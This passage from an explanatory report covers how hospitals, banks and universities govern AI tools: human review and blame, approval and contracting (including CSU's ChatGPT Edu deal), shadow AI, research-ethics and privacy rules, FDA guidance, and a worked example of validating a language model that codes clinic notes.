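An institution with a limited budget should probably start with those simple programs, then send the notes they flag to a second reader and check a sample of the rest. Source links are useful if a reviewer can quickly verify what they lead to. More training alone looks like a weak remedy, because the physicians in Pakistan had already received 20 hours of it.

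### Who takes the blame

Some critics think that human review mainly protects the organisation. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical chatbot that recommends medicines a patient should not take together or at all. The nurse who now has to check the chatbot is blamed for missing the error, while the chatbot is not. The paper uses the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

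Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that if people cannot do the checking a policy assigns them, the policy also makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. The reviewer remains liable for errors even though the organisation benefits from the time the tool saves. California's AB 2575, which would stop a hospital from blaming a nurse's failure to override the software, responds to the same worry.

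Some evidence supports review by a person. Chanda's physicians did better with the model than alone, and the loan officers in Lu's and Chen's studies added something the algorithm lacked. Accountability may also make people more careful. In the first round of Jung's experiment, before the chatbot was introduced, doubling the officers' performance pay made them more accurate about male applicants and closed the approval gap between men and women. A doctor who bore no responsibility for a note would have less reason to read it. Review also gives patients, borrowers and students someone who can hear an objection and change the result, which matters even if that person catches few errors unprompted.

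The reply holds only for reviewers who can affect the outcome. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, set out two conditions for moral responsibility: a person understands the situation, and her actions contribute to the outcome. In their experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical moments, and software limited them to six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People given one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, while those given two felt as responsible as those given six. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in only 44 of 2,800 decisions, probably because it could not save the drone. The researchers call this a pseudo-choice and warn designers against offering one to satisfy a rule on oversight.

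A doctor with thirty seconds to check a note about a patient he never met is in much the same position. He can refuse to sign, but he can't tell when he should. If the hospital has found that its checks catch 40 per cent of errors and still allows him thirty seconds, the errors he misses are largely its responsibility. A doctor who signed the note unread, despite having the time, the transcript and the authority to correct it, has a much weaker claim to be a scapegoat.

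## How organisations approve, restrict and monitor AI tools

Hospitals, banks and universities increasingly follow a set procedure for decisions about AI tools. For example, how much time a doctor has to check an AI scribe's note depends on decisions the hospital made before she first used it. In a complete procedure, the organisation lists the tools in use, takes requests, ranks them by risk, reviews privacy and security, runs a pilot, agrees purchase terms, releases the tool to named users, monitors it, reports incidents and, if necessary, withdraws it. No single law prescribes this sequence, but outside rules make some steps much more demanding in one sector than in another.

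### Listing tools and taking requests

Banks keep inventories of their models because supervisors expect them to, and banks in the EU must also register their technology contracts. American hospitals have no firm equivalent yet, although the proposed changes to HIPAA's Security Rule would require a written inventory of AI software. Universities rarely have to keep an inventory, and theirs would be the hardest to complete because departments buy their own software and suppliers add AI features to products already in use. In *The Impact of AI on Work in Higher Education*, a survey by EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, one employee said they can't always tell when a suggestion comes from AI.

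A useful request covers what the tool is for, who will use it, what information it will receive and what happens if it is wrong. Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland collected ideas through a working group instead of waiting for departments to ask. According to *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (Carra, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025), the group's 30 members, including clinicians from 11 departments, patient advocates, lawyers and technical staff, met monthly for six months. They used a survey of members to cut their list of possible uses to seven. At that point they favoured a chatbot to help with clinical decisions.

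The organisers then presented each use in detail at a workshop, and after a discussion the members ranked all seven anonymously on six criteria. The chatbot fell to fourth place overall and came last for safety. In this table, 1 is the best rank for safety and lower totals are better. The last column gives the total without safety.

| Proposed use | Safety rank | Total of six ranks | Total without safety |
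|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying incident reports | 1 | 19 | 18 |
| Rewriting documents for patients | 2 | 19 | 17 |
| Drafting discharge letters | 6 | 22 | 16 |
| Chatbot for clinical decisions | 7 | 23 | 16 |
| Summarising notes and patient history | 4 | 24 | 20 |
| Analysing patients' feedback and complaints | 3 | 26 | 23 |
| Chatbot for education and literature | 5 | 35 | 30 |

Without the safety criterion, the clinical chatbot would have tied for first place. Even with it, the chatbot finished only four points behind the leaders, because its first place for quality of care offset its last place for safety. A hospital that wants to exclude dangerous tools would do better to set a minimum safety standard and rank only the uses that meet it. The members volunteered, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and they ranked ideas rather than working products.

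### Risk tiers and the privacy review

When assessing risk, a hospital first asks whether the tool is a medical device, because that determines whether a regulator may already have reviewed it. A bank looks mainly at the consequences of failure and what the software can do by itself, as in the OCC's illustrative tiers. A European university must check whether the tool will mark work, select applicants or watch for cheating, since the AI Act treats these uses as high-risk. An American university can decide whether to use risk tiers and how to define them.

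In *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance*, Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci (2026) also consider how far an error can spread, which matters in all three sectors. They recommend extra controls for systems whose output affects several departments or organisations. The pharmacy, the billing office and the next hospital may all rely on an AI scribe's notes, so by this test the scribe belongs in a higher tier than a tool that one team uses for its own drafts.

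In the privacy and security review, an American hospital checks for a business associate agreement and analyses the risks to patient data. A bank checks that the supplier meets its security programme, and a university checks that it keeps direct control of student records. Meeting these requirements can add costs. Lausanne's rules require staff to de-identify patient data before sending it to an outside supplier, and without reliable software, they might have to read every document. The hospital could instead run a model on its own machines, but Carra and colleagues estimate that the hardware for a model with 65 billion parameters costs $60,000 or more, excluding electricity and staff.

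### A pilot that the tool can fail

A pilot is most useful if the organisation decides beforehand which results would make it reject the tool. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a bank that tested each new model for lending to mid-sized companies on 100 existing client files. Relationship managers compared the model's recommendations with their own. When they disagreed, the model's developers investigated whether it had picked up a real pattern or a quirk of the data. The bank approved a model only when agreement was high enough and staff understood the remaining differences.

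A fault that affects 2 per cent of files has about a 13 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, so the bank was right to continue sampling after release. Agreement with managers is also an imperfect test, because a model can have the same biases as they do. But banking supervisors have long expected validation, and this has made such testing routine for banks.

American hospitals have less guidance on pass marks, beyond the Joint Commission's voluntary advice to ask how well a tool works on local patients. A hospital could require an AI scribe to make no more than four serious omissions in 200 notes, and to do no worse for patients with strong accents. In the EDUCAUSE survey, 65 per cent of university employees said their institution's AI strategy included pilots. Only 13 per cent said their institution measured the return on AI tools, and most of those were not sure how. Many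 university pilots therefore probably have no pass mark tied to results.

### What a campus-wide contract contains

The *OpenAI Services Agreement* (2026) is the contract that the California State University (CSU) system signed in January 2025 for ChatGPT Edu, a version of ChatGPT for universities. It replaces any terms that users accept by clicking a button and bars OpenAI from training models on CSU's content. OpenAI must assess its security risks at least once a year and, on request, provide an independent auditor's report on its security controls. If an update makes the product materially worse, CSU can end the contract with 30 days' notice and receive a partial refund.

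The contract gives CSU much less protection against wrong answers. CSU is "solely responsible" for judging whether output is accurate and suitable, so it would have to deal with the consequences if the chatbot gave a student the wrong graduation requirements. For most claims, neither side owes more than CSU paid in the previous twelve months, although this cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality.

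According to California State University's *Reimagining AI in Higher Education*, an advisory committee on generative AI first met in January 2024, but CSU did not create a subcommittee on privacy, security and procurement until April 2025, three months after signing the contract. According to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026), the $17 million deal was a "no-bid contract", so CSU had no competing bids to compare on price or terms.

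CSU renewed its ChatGPT Edu contract in May 2026 for three years at $13 million a year, while facing $144 million in budget cuts (Local News Matters, 2026). Staff had petitioned against renewal, arguing that the product was not designed for education. Supporters replied that without it, students and staff would use free versions with weaker data protection.

CSU has about 533,000 students and employees, so its OpenAI contract costs roughly $24 a year for each. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that about 47 per cent have activated their accounts, which raises the cost to about $52 per active account. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* lists a price of $144 a year per licence, down from $240, with daily usage limits. A campus-wide licence can be cheaper per active account than individual licences even when half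 the accounts go unused, but activating an account does not mean using it regularly.

### Release to named users

JPMorgan Chase released its internal assistant more gradually. The bank restricted staff use of ChatGPT in February 2023, and Estrada (2023), in *A major bank has banned ChatGPT*, asked whether other companies should follow. In July 2024 the bank gave many employees in its asset and wealth management division LLM Suite, its own assistant built on OpenAI's technology. In an internal memo, it told them to think of the tool as a research analyst, according to Fortune (2024). NBC San Diego reported that 60,000 employees had access about eighteen months after the restriction. JPMorganChase reports that LLM Suite reached 200,000 users within eight months, partly because of employee demand.

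Releasing a tool to one division first limits the damage if it fails, and individual accounts let a bank trace who asked what. Because of the SEC's record-keeping rules, its brokerage staff also need a tool that saves their business communications. Hospitals need named accounts because HIPAA's Security Rule requires a unique identifier for every user of a system that holds patient data. A university can release a tool much more widely because students may share their own work as they please. LAist reports that California State University paid for 40,000 users in the first half of 2025 and for 500,000 from that July. Users sign in through their campus accounts, according to the university's San Bernardino campus.

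CSU opened the tool to everyone before its lecturers had agreed on how students could use it. In February 2026 the student association complained that some professors encouraged AI while others penalised any perceived use. CSU promised clearer guidance when it renewed the contract that May, but gave no details.

### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

Once a tool is in use, someone has to be responsible for each problem it raises. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank whose fraud-detection model, which was not generative, made sound predictions that staff handled badly. Alerts went to the wrong team or stayed open because nobody was responsible for the next step, and customer service staff sometimes contacted clients before the fraud team had confirmed anything. The bank mapped the process and assigned each decision to a team. A hospital that collects complaints about its AI scribe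 also needs to decide who can correct a note, who tells the supplier and who can switch the scribe off.

Regulations set very different deadlines for reporting incidents. American banks must tell their federal regulator about a serious computer-security incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred. Hospitals have up to 60 days to tell patients about a breach of their data. If a tool is a medical device, a hospital must tell the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days about a death the tool may have caused, and must tell the manufacturer about a serious injury. This requirement does not apply to an AI scribe that is not a medical device, even if it omits an allergy from a patient's notes.

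FERPA does not require universities to report breaches, so breach reporting depends more on state law and universities' contracts. CSU's contract gives OpenAI 72 hours to report a "Security Incident", which it defines as unauthorised use or disclosure of university data. A month of wrong answers about financial aid would not count, so CSU would have to discover the problem itself, for example by checking a sample of answers each week.

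Organisations need to prepare for withdrawing a tool because staff come to depend on it. HIPAA's Security Rule requires hospitals to plan for working through an emergency that damages their systems, and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to plan for replacing important suppliers. Universities mostly have to plan on their own initiative. CSU can export its data when the contract ends, and OpenAI must then delete its copies within 30 days, but these terms would not help a lecturer whose assignments require ChatGPT if access ended in the middle of a semester.

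### How many organisations use AI, and how they govern it

The main 2026 source on finance is the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*. Its researchers surveyed 203 fintechs (technology-based financial companies), 149 traditional institutions, 146 AI suppliers and 130 regulators between October 2025 and January 2026. Participation was voluntary, and 37 per cent of the financial firms had 50 or fewer employees, so the results are a poor guide to large banks.

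Of the financial firms, 81 per cent were adopting AI at some level, and 71 per cent were adopting generative AI. Traditional institutions were slightly more likely than fintechs to be adopting generative AI (75 against 69 per cent), but less likely to be adopting agents (45 against 57 per cent). Governance lagged behind adoption. Of the 263 firms that answered a question on bias, 65 per cent did not monitor their models for it, and only 24 per cent of regulators collected data on how firms were adopting AI. Regulators were more likely than firms to place primary responsibility for harm on the regulated institution (38 against 18 per cent).

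The best hospital figures are older and do not focus on generative AI. Using a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association, Nong and colleagues reported in 2025 that 65 per cent of US hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61 per cent had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had tested them for bias.

EDUCAUSE surveyed 1,960 university employees, about nine in ten of them American, in autumn 2025. Managers made up 39 per cent of the sample and lecturers only 12 per cent. Ninety-four per cent had used AI for work in the previous six months, but only 54 per cent knew of any policy on it. Even among cybersecurity and privacy staff, 30 per cent knew of none, which suggests that many universities had no policy. CSU's own survey drew responses from about 80,000 students, 6,000 academic staff and 7,300 other staff, according to Campus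 Technology's *CSU Shares AI Learnings in Systemwide Survey* (2026). Ninety-five per cent of respondents had used generative AI, but fewer than one student in five took part, and students who use AI may have been more likely to answer.

The three sectors' AI policies are harder to compare than their use of AI. In EDUCAUSE's survey, 5 per cent of respondents said their institution discouraged or prohibited AI at work, while NBC San Diego cites a figure of 27 per cent for organisations that had banned public generative AI at least temporarily. Universities may be more permissive, or the figures may differ because the 27 per cent figure, which covers a wider range of organisations, is older. The 160 policies that Jiao and colleagues collected cannot settle the question, because they exclude companies without a policy and their healthcare group consists mainly of drug makers and health technology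 firms, not hospitals.

### Shadow AI

Wolters Kluwer (2026) commissioned an online survey of 256 care providers and 262 administrators in American health systems in December 2025. The company sells AI products to hospitals, so it benefits from concern about unauthorised AI use. Forty per cent of respondents had encountered unauthorised tools at work. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17 per cent admitted using one (15 per cent of providers and 19 per cent of administrators). One in ten had used one for direct patient care. The true rates may be higher, because people do not readily admit to breaking their employer's rules.

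Half the respondents cited a need to work faster. More than a quarter of the providers and a tenth of the administrators cited curiosity, according to Healthcare Dive. Not knowing the rules probably contributes too, since only 29 per cent of providers and 17 per cent of administrators knew their organisation's main AI policies.

In the EDUCAUSE survey, 56 per cent of respondents had used AI tools for work that their university did not provide. That is about three times the hospital figure, but the two are not directly comparable because the hospital survey asked about unauthorised tools, and a university may allow tools it does not provide. Recent figures for banks are scarce. Jiao and colleagues cite a Salesforce survey across industries in which more than half of those using generative AI at work used unapproved tools, but it dates from the early period when few employers offered better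 tools.

Organisations often try to reduce the use of outside AI tools by offering an approved one, but the university figures suggest that this helps less than they hope. Only 10 per cent of employees who wanted AI tools had access to none of those they wanted, so most of those who used outside tools must have had at least one suitable tool from their university. Half of the employees who wanted AI tools had access to some but not all of their preferred ones. Staff may turn to outside tools because they prefer another model, reach a usage limit or find the approved version slower. A first approved tool might make more difference for academic staff, among whom 23 per cent had access to none of the tools they wanted.

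At CSU, too, many students seem to have kept their personal accounts. In its survey, 84 per cent of the students who responded said they used ChatGPT, but fewer than half of students and staff had activated their free university accounts by September 2026. The two figures cover different groups, and the survey may have over-represented enthusiasts.

Approved tools may still reduce shadow AI, because its use might have been even higher without them. An employer could test this by giving the tool to half its departments first and comparing both groups' visits to outside chatbots on its network before and after. Network records would miss personal phones, so the employer would also need to survey staff anonymously. JPMorgan Chase's rapid release shows that demand for an approved tool can be very high, but the number of users doesn't measure how many people have stopped using other tools.

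### Does regulation slow adoption?

Business groups often argue that it does. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance asked 344 financial firms about their main difficulties in adopting AI, and EDUCAUSE asked university employees about the challenges of using it for work. The questions differ, so the columns below are more useful for ranking obstacles within a sector than for comparing sectors.

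| Obstacle | Financial firms | University employees |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills or expertise | 41% | 55% |
| Poor or unavailable data | 40% | Not offered |
| Lack of money | 29% | 38% |
| Technology and infrastructure | 28% | Not offered |
| Legal and regulatory environment | 23% | Not offered |
| Weak internal governance | No figure | 36% |
| Inadequate purchasing procedures | No figure | 13% |

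Financial firms named skills and data as obstacles to using AI far more often than regulation. This probably understates the effect of rules, because firms that regulation had deterred from using AI had little reason to answer. Some of the data problems are also legal. When asked about their financial clients' data, 72 per cent of AI suppliers cited poor quality, 46 per cent cited old and disconnected systems, and 41 per cent cited restrictions on sharing, including privacy law.

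Uncertainty about rules can also slow adoption. The firms' most common request to regulators was for clearer guidance, made by 69 per cent. In workshops run by the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, participants said that banks remained cautious about generative AI partly because some supervisors had not given detailed guidance. Those banks wanted more guidance, though not necessarily stricter rules.

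JPMorgan Chase first restricted AI tools and later released one widely to its staff, under the same federal guidance on models and the same customer privacy law. The law may have made the bank cautious in 2023, but it did not change, so it cannot explain why the bank's policy did. A more likely reason is that the bank had a version it controlled, since NBC San Diego lists leaks of sensitive information, invented answers and compliance as the main risks of staff use.

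The strongest support for the claim comes from Lausanne, where Carra and colleagues conclude that regulation and infrastructure significantly limit what the hospital can introduce immediately, and that administrative uses are the practical place to start. The two constraints are hard to separate because data protection rules create much of the need for expensive machines. The effect of medical device law is easier to isolate because it places heavy demands on the clinical chatbot but barely affects the tool that classifies incident reports. Such rules appear to affect which uses a hospital introduces first more than whether it adopts AI at all.

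Staff attitudes affect AI use even where outside rules are light. The Los Angeles Times (2026) reports that CSU's survey found high distrust of AI-generated content, widespread fear for jobs and a desire for more training. Among the few university employees in the EDUCAUSE survey who had not recently used AI for work, 58 per cent had not wanted to and 50 per cent had not needed to. Only 15 people cited uncertainty about policy, so a simpler approval form would probably not win over these non-users.

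Opinion surveys cannot measure how much each obstacle delays adoption. Differences between state laws could provide a better test. For example, researchers could compare how many therapists used AI scribes in Illinois and in neighbouring states before and after August 2025, when the Illinois rule on written consent took effect. Therapists in those states buy much the same products at similar prices, so a gap that opened afterwards would be evidence that the rule had slowed adoption.

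## Using AI on patient, customer and student records in research

A study comparing AI scribes in Illinois and neighbouring states would need data about therapists and perhaps about their clients. An organisation that uses such data freely in its own work often needs further permission to use it for research. In the United States, whether a project needs a committee's approval depends largely on what it is meant to find out.

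### Research or improvement work

The Common Rule, the set of federal rules on research with people, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", meaning knowledge that applies beyond the place that produced it. An institutional review board (IRB), called a research ethics committee in many countries, normally reviews such research before it begins. A hospital that only wants to improve its own service does not need an IRB's approval.

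A hospital that checks 500 AI-written notes to decide whether to renew its scribe contract is doing improvement work. It is doing research if it checks the same notes to learn whether AI scribes in general omit more allergies when a patient speaks through an interpreter. A plan to publish does not by itself make the work research, since the federal office that oversees the Common Rule accepts that hospitals may publish accounts of their own improvement work. Under HIPAA, quality reviews count as health care operations unless their primary purpose is to produce generalisable knowledge, so a project with two aims can be operations under HIPAA and research under the Common Rule.

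Well-intentioned hospital research can still fall short on ethics review. In 2006 Pronovost and colleagues reported that a programme built around a short checklist had cut bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units by up to 66 per cent. The next year, federal officials told Johns Hopkins University, which led the study, that it should have had a fuller ethics review. The programme stopped collecting data until officials cleared it to continue in 2008.

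Many studies of existing records are exempt from full review, for example if researchers record nothing that could readily identify anyone or if HIPAA already governs their use of the records. Most institutions don't let researchers decide that their own studies are exempt.

The Common Rule covers human-subjects research funded or conducted by most federal agencies, and some institutions apply it to all their human-subjects research. The FDA has similar rules for studies of the products it regulates, whoever funds them. A supplier that tests a new diagnostic chatbot on patients therefore generally needs IRB approval.

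Most research inside banks falls under neither set of rules. A user researcher can interview customers about a chatbot, and a data scientist can send two versions of a late-payment message to 50,000 borrowers, without IRB approval. Both must still follow laws on privacy, discrimination and deception, but no independent reviewer has to consider whether the experiment is fair to the borrowers. In 2014 Facebook and academic collaborators reported that they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to test whether moods spread between people. Cornell University's IRB had not reviewed the work because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes, and the journal that published the study later issued an expression of concern about consent. A bank could avoid a similar dispute by having people outside the project review any experiment that might leave customers worse off.

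User researchers and data scientists in hospitals and universities move from product improvement into research more easily, because their employers often have an IRB. A researcher who watches nurses use a new AI scribe to fix its screens is improving a product. If she wants to draw general conclusions about how nurses check AI text, the nurses become research participants. They may worry that their manager will see how many errors each of them missed, so she should promise to report only group results and keep that promise.

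The United Kingdom's Health Research Authority makes a similar distinction. Service evaluation and clinical audit do not need approval from a research ethics committee, while most research in the health service does.

### Four routes to patient records

Once a project counts as research, HIPAA offers four main routes to the records.

| Route | What the researcher receives | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
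| Patient authorisation | Whatever the signed form describes | Each patient agrees in writing |
| Waiver | Identifiable records, kept to the minimum necessary | An IRB or privacy board finds that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the research is not practicable without the waiver and the records |
| Limited data set | Records without names, contact details, record numbers or other direct identifiers; dates, towns and full postcodes may stay | A data use agreement that forbids the recipient to identify or contact patients |
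| De-identified data | Records that pass Safe Harbor or expert determination | None under HIPAA |

The board can grant a waiver only if it sees a plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as the research allows. A researcher can also look through records at the hospital to plan a study, for instance to count how many notes mention penicillin, as long as she takes no patient information away.

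A limited data set suits tables better than clinic notes. Deleting the name column from a spreadsheet is quick, but removing names from notes requires the same imperfect tools as de-identification, and the only advantage over de-identification is that the hospital can keep dates and places.

Permission to study records does not automatically include permission to send them to an AI supplier. A researcher who receives a limited data set from another hospital may disclose it only as the data use agreement allows, so she should check that the agreement covers the supplier before she uploads anything.

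The GDPR lets researchers use health data without consent if national or EU law provides for it and the researchers apply safeguards. In England, researchers outside the care team who need identifiable notes without consent must apply for approval under the National Health Service Act 2006. From March 2029 the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, will let researchers apply to national bodies for access to most kinds of health data. They will analyse the data on secure systems and may not download anything that identifies a patient.

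### What NIH allows with controlled-access data

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, shares some human data only with researchers whose specific request it has approved. NIH (2026) announced in June that its All of Us programme, which has its own terms of access, links more than 535,000 whole genome sequences to nearly 482,000 health records.

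NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) explains that researchers who enter controlled-access genomic data, or the health information attached to it, into a public AI tool break their existing agreement with NIH, which forbids sharing the data with anyone NIH has not approved. Using an enterprise account whose supplier does not train on the data probably does not solve the problem by itself, since the supplier would still receive the data.

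Researchers may train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use. NIH treats the trained model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data, so researchers may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users and must delete it when the project closes. They can apply to renew the project.

The restriction addresses a real risk, because models can reproduce their training data. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 suspicious outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and confirmed that 604 were memorised from its training text, some of which contained people's names and contact details. In its 2025 *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NIH asked for ways to prevent such leaks while still encouraging new tools. NIH's Susan Gregurick told GovCIO Media that further policies might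 follow.

If a team publishes a result and then deletes the model, anyone who wants to check the result would have to get NIH's approval, train a new model and hope that it behaves like the old one. The American Medical Informatics Association, a professional society, has urged NIH to support reproducible AI development within controlled-access systems (AMIA, 2026). NIH could, for example, keep the models itself and let approved users run them.

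In a draft policy, NIH (2025) also proposed extending controlled access beyond genomic data to personal health data, individual results from clinical trials and images of the face or head, among other types, in all the human research it supports. Researchers could share such data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement provided for it. Repositories would have to review each request, verify the requester's identity and meet a security standard. A website that only requires users to register would not qualify. NIH accepted comments until 18 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version.

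### AI evidence in drug applications

A drug company that uses AI to produce evidence for the FDA has to show that the output is credible for that purpose. The FDA's draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), sets out a seven-step method. The company defines the question the model will help answer, describes the model's exact role (its "context of use"), assesses the risk, plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate.

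Risk depends on model influence (how much the answer relies on the model compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how bad a wrong answer would be). The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical drugs.

| | Drug A, in a clinical trial | Drug B, in a factory |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which participants can go home after a dose instead of staying for 24 hours? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
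| Model's role | Predicts who is at low risk of a life-threatening reaction | Checks images of every vial |
| Other evidence | None | Staff measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence | High | High |
| Risk | High | Medium |

Suppose a company wants a language model to read clinic notes and count strokes among patients who took its drug. If the count rests on the model alone, the model's influence is high. Having doctors check every stroke the model finds would reduce that influence, but it would catch only false alarms. Strokes the model missed would stay uncounted, so the drug could still appear safer than it is. The company would also need doctors to read a sample of the notes in which the model found no stroke.

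The FDA sets no pass mark for models, but it expects stricter criteria for riskier ones and may ask for details of a model's design and development data. A company that rents a commercial language model may be unable to supply those details. If a model proves inadequate, a company can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, add controls, change the method or give up that use.

The guidance excludes drug discovery and office tasks such as drafting an application. According to RAPS, FDA official Tala Fakhouri described a grey area in running trials and in manufacturing, where the use of AI may never appear in the application but inspectors can still examine it.

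The method is not binding, and the guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page and a Drug Discovery News timeline. The FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the same page. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles on AI in drug development (FDA, 2026). *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA also plans guidance on checking AI software used in manufacturing and clinical studies. Turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of this work uncertain, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). FDA officials are seeing more submissions that combine AI with evidence from ordinary care, according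 to RAPS's *DIA*. Companies that follow the draft method now are at least preparing answers to questions the FDA is likely to ask.

### Research inside a bank

US privacy law leaves a bank fairly free to analyse its own customers' records. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley rules don't cover aggregate figures or data without personal identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers, which is a much looser test than Safe Harbor. The JPMorganChase Institute publishes economic research based on de-identified data about the bank's customers. A bank employee who wants to publish is more likely to be limited by restrictions other than privacy law.

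Examination reports, ratings and examiners' criticisms are confidential supervisory information. They belong to the regulator even when they are stored on the bank's server, and staff who disclose them without permission can face prosecution. A bank's data scientist therefore cannot write that examiners criticised the loan summariser, or even that they had no objection to it. She also cannot paste an examination letter into a personal chatbot account to get a summary.

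Inside information is material information about a company that investors do not yet have. Brokers must have procedures to prevent its misuse, and banks keep the teams that work on mergers apart from those that trade or advise investors. A language model trained on emails from the whole bank could reveal a merger to traders or advisers in its answers. Researchers should exclude the deal teams' documents or restrict the model to people already entitled to see them.

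Financial research also relies on prices, ratings and news that banks license from data companies. The licences often forbid passing the data on, and some restrict using it to train AI. A researcher may be able to publish her code but not the data, so another team would have to buy the same licence to repeat the analysis. She should also check whether the licence allows her to send the data to an outside model.

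Finally, employers usually review a paper before staff submit it. The review can catch a customer's details or a deal that is still secret, but it also lets a bank block a finding because it is embarrassing. A paper that analyses particular shares may count as a research report, in which case FINRA's separate rules apply. SEC rules limit the employer's control by forbidding anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the SEC.

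### Research on one's own students

Suppose Ana Costa's history lecturer plans to give AI feedback to a randomly chosen half of the class and publish a study of whether it improves their essays. She can already read the essays because she teaches the course, but under FERPA that access does not permit her to disclose them for research. To do that, she needs the students' written consent, properly de-identified essays or an exception to the consent requirement.

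FERPA's studies exception lets a university disclose records without consent to an organisation that conducts a study for it or on its behalf. The study must aim to develop or validate tests, administer student aid or improve instruction. A written agreement must state the study's purpose, scope and duration and the records involved, and the organisation must destroy the identifiable information when the study no longer needs it. An education research firm that evaluates AI feedback at the university's request could qualify. The lecturer's own project probably would not qualify if the university had not commissioned it. An AI company that wants essays to improve its product would not qualify.

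Consent is difficult because the lecturer also marks the students' work. A student may agree for fear that refusing will lower their marks, even if the lecturer would never penalise them. A colleague should therefore explain the study, collect the forms and keep them from the lecturer until the final marks are in. Students who decline should get the same teaching, and they should be able to earn any extra credit through another task of similar length. If the lecturer believes that the feedback will help, she can give it to the other half of the class later in the term.

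An IRB may find the project exempt because the Common Rule exempts research on normal educational practices that is unlikely to harm students' learning. The exemption covers only the ethics review, so FERPA's requirements still apply.

### Coding 5,000 clinic notes

Suppose a hospital team wants to know how often clinic notes that mention a penicillin allergy also record what happened to the patient, such as a rash or difficulty breathing. That detail affects which antibiotics doctors prescribe later. The team has 5,000 notes and wants a language model to code each one "recorded" or "not recorded". Reading them at three minutes each would take a person 250 hours.

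The team hopes to draw conclusions about clinic notes in general, so the study counts as research. It will probably be exempt from full IRB review or qualify for a quicker one, but the team still needs a legal basis under HIPAA for using the records. It asks for a waiver of patient authorization because many of the 5,000 patients will have moved or died, and those who replied might differ from those who did not. It promises to store the codes separately from the names and to destroy the key linking them after the analysis. It also plans what to do if a reader finds a patient with a severe penicillin allergy and a current prescription for penicillin, since the key would let the team warn that patient's doctor.

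The team then chooses a system, subject to the hospital's internal approval. It could use a hosted model under the hospital's business associate agreement, after checking that the agreement covers research, or run an open model on the hospital's own machines. If the open model is nearly as accurate, it is the better choice for research because the team can keep the exact model file indefinitely.

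The team writes its coding rules and tests prompts on 100 notes, then draws a random sample of 400 others for validation. Two clinicians code these 400 notes separately, without seeing the model's answers, and settle their disagreements, which takes 40 hours of reading. The team should also report how often the clinicians disagreed, since a model cannot be expected to agree with them more often than they agree with each other. Suppose comparing the model's codes with the clinicians' gives these results.

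| Model's code | Clinicians: recorded | Clinicians: not recorded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 108 | 14 | 122 |
| Not recorded | 12 | 266 | 278 |
| Total | 120 | 280 | 400 |

The model agreed with the clinicians on 374 notes, or 93.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 90.6 to 95.5). This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "not recorded" would have scored 70 per cent. The model found 90 per cent of the notes that recorded a reaction, with a wider interval of 83 to 94 because there were only 120 such notes.

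Suppose the model codes 1,525 of the 5,000 notes (30.5 per cent) as recording a reaction. In the sample of 400 hand-coded notes, it found 122 reactions where the clinicians found 120, an overstatement of half a percentage point, so the team corrects its estimate to 30 per cent. Angelopoulos and colleagues described a general version of this correction in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. The margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. The 400 hand-coded notes alone would have given the same estimate with a margin of about 4.3 points. To match the model-assisted result, the clinicians would have had to code about 1,100 notes, so the model saved them about 700 notes, or 70 hours of reading. Without the 400 hand-coded notes, the team could not have known how far to trust the model.

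The wrong codes nearly cancel out in the total, but they may not within a smaller group. If 12 of the notes that recorded a reaction came from visits with an interpreter, and the model found eight of them, its true detection rate for such visits could be anywhere from 39 to 86 per cent. A team that wants to compare patients with and without interpreters should hand-code many more notes from interpreted visits.

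The team should also use a dated version of the model, which suppliers often offer, instead of a product name that always points to the latest one. It should save the version, date, settings, full prompt and every raw answer. Prompts that contain notes are patient information, so the team can publish the prompt template but not the filled-in prompts. If the supplier retires the version before the paper appears, the team can run the 400 notes through the replacement and report how the results differ.

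### When the model or the prompt changes the result

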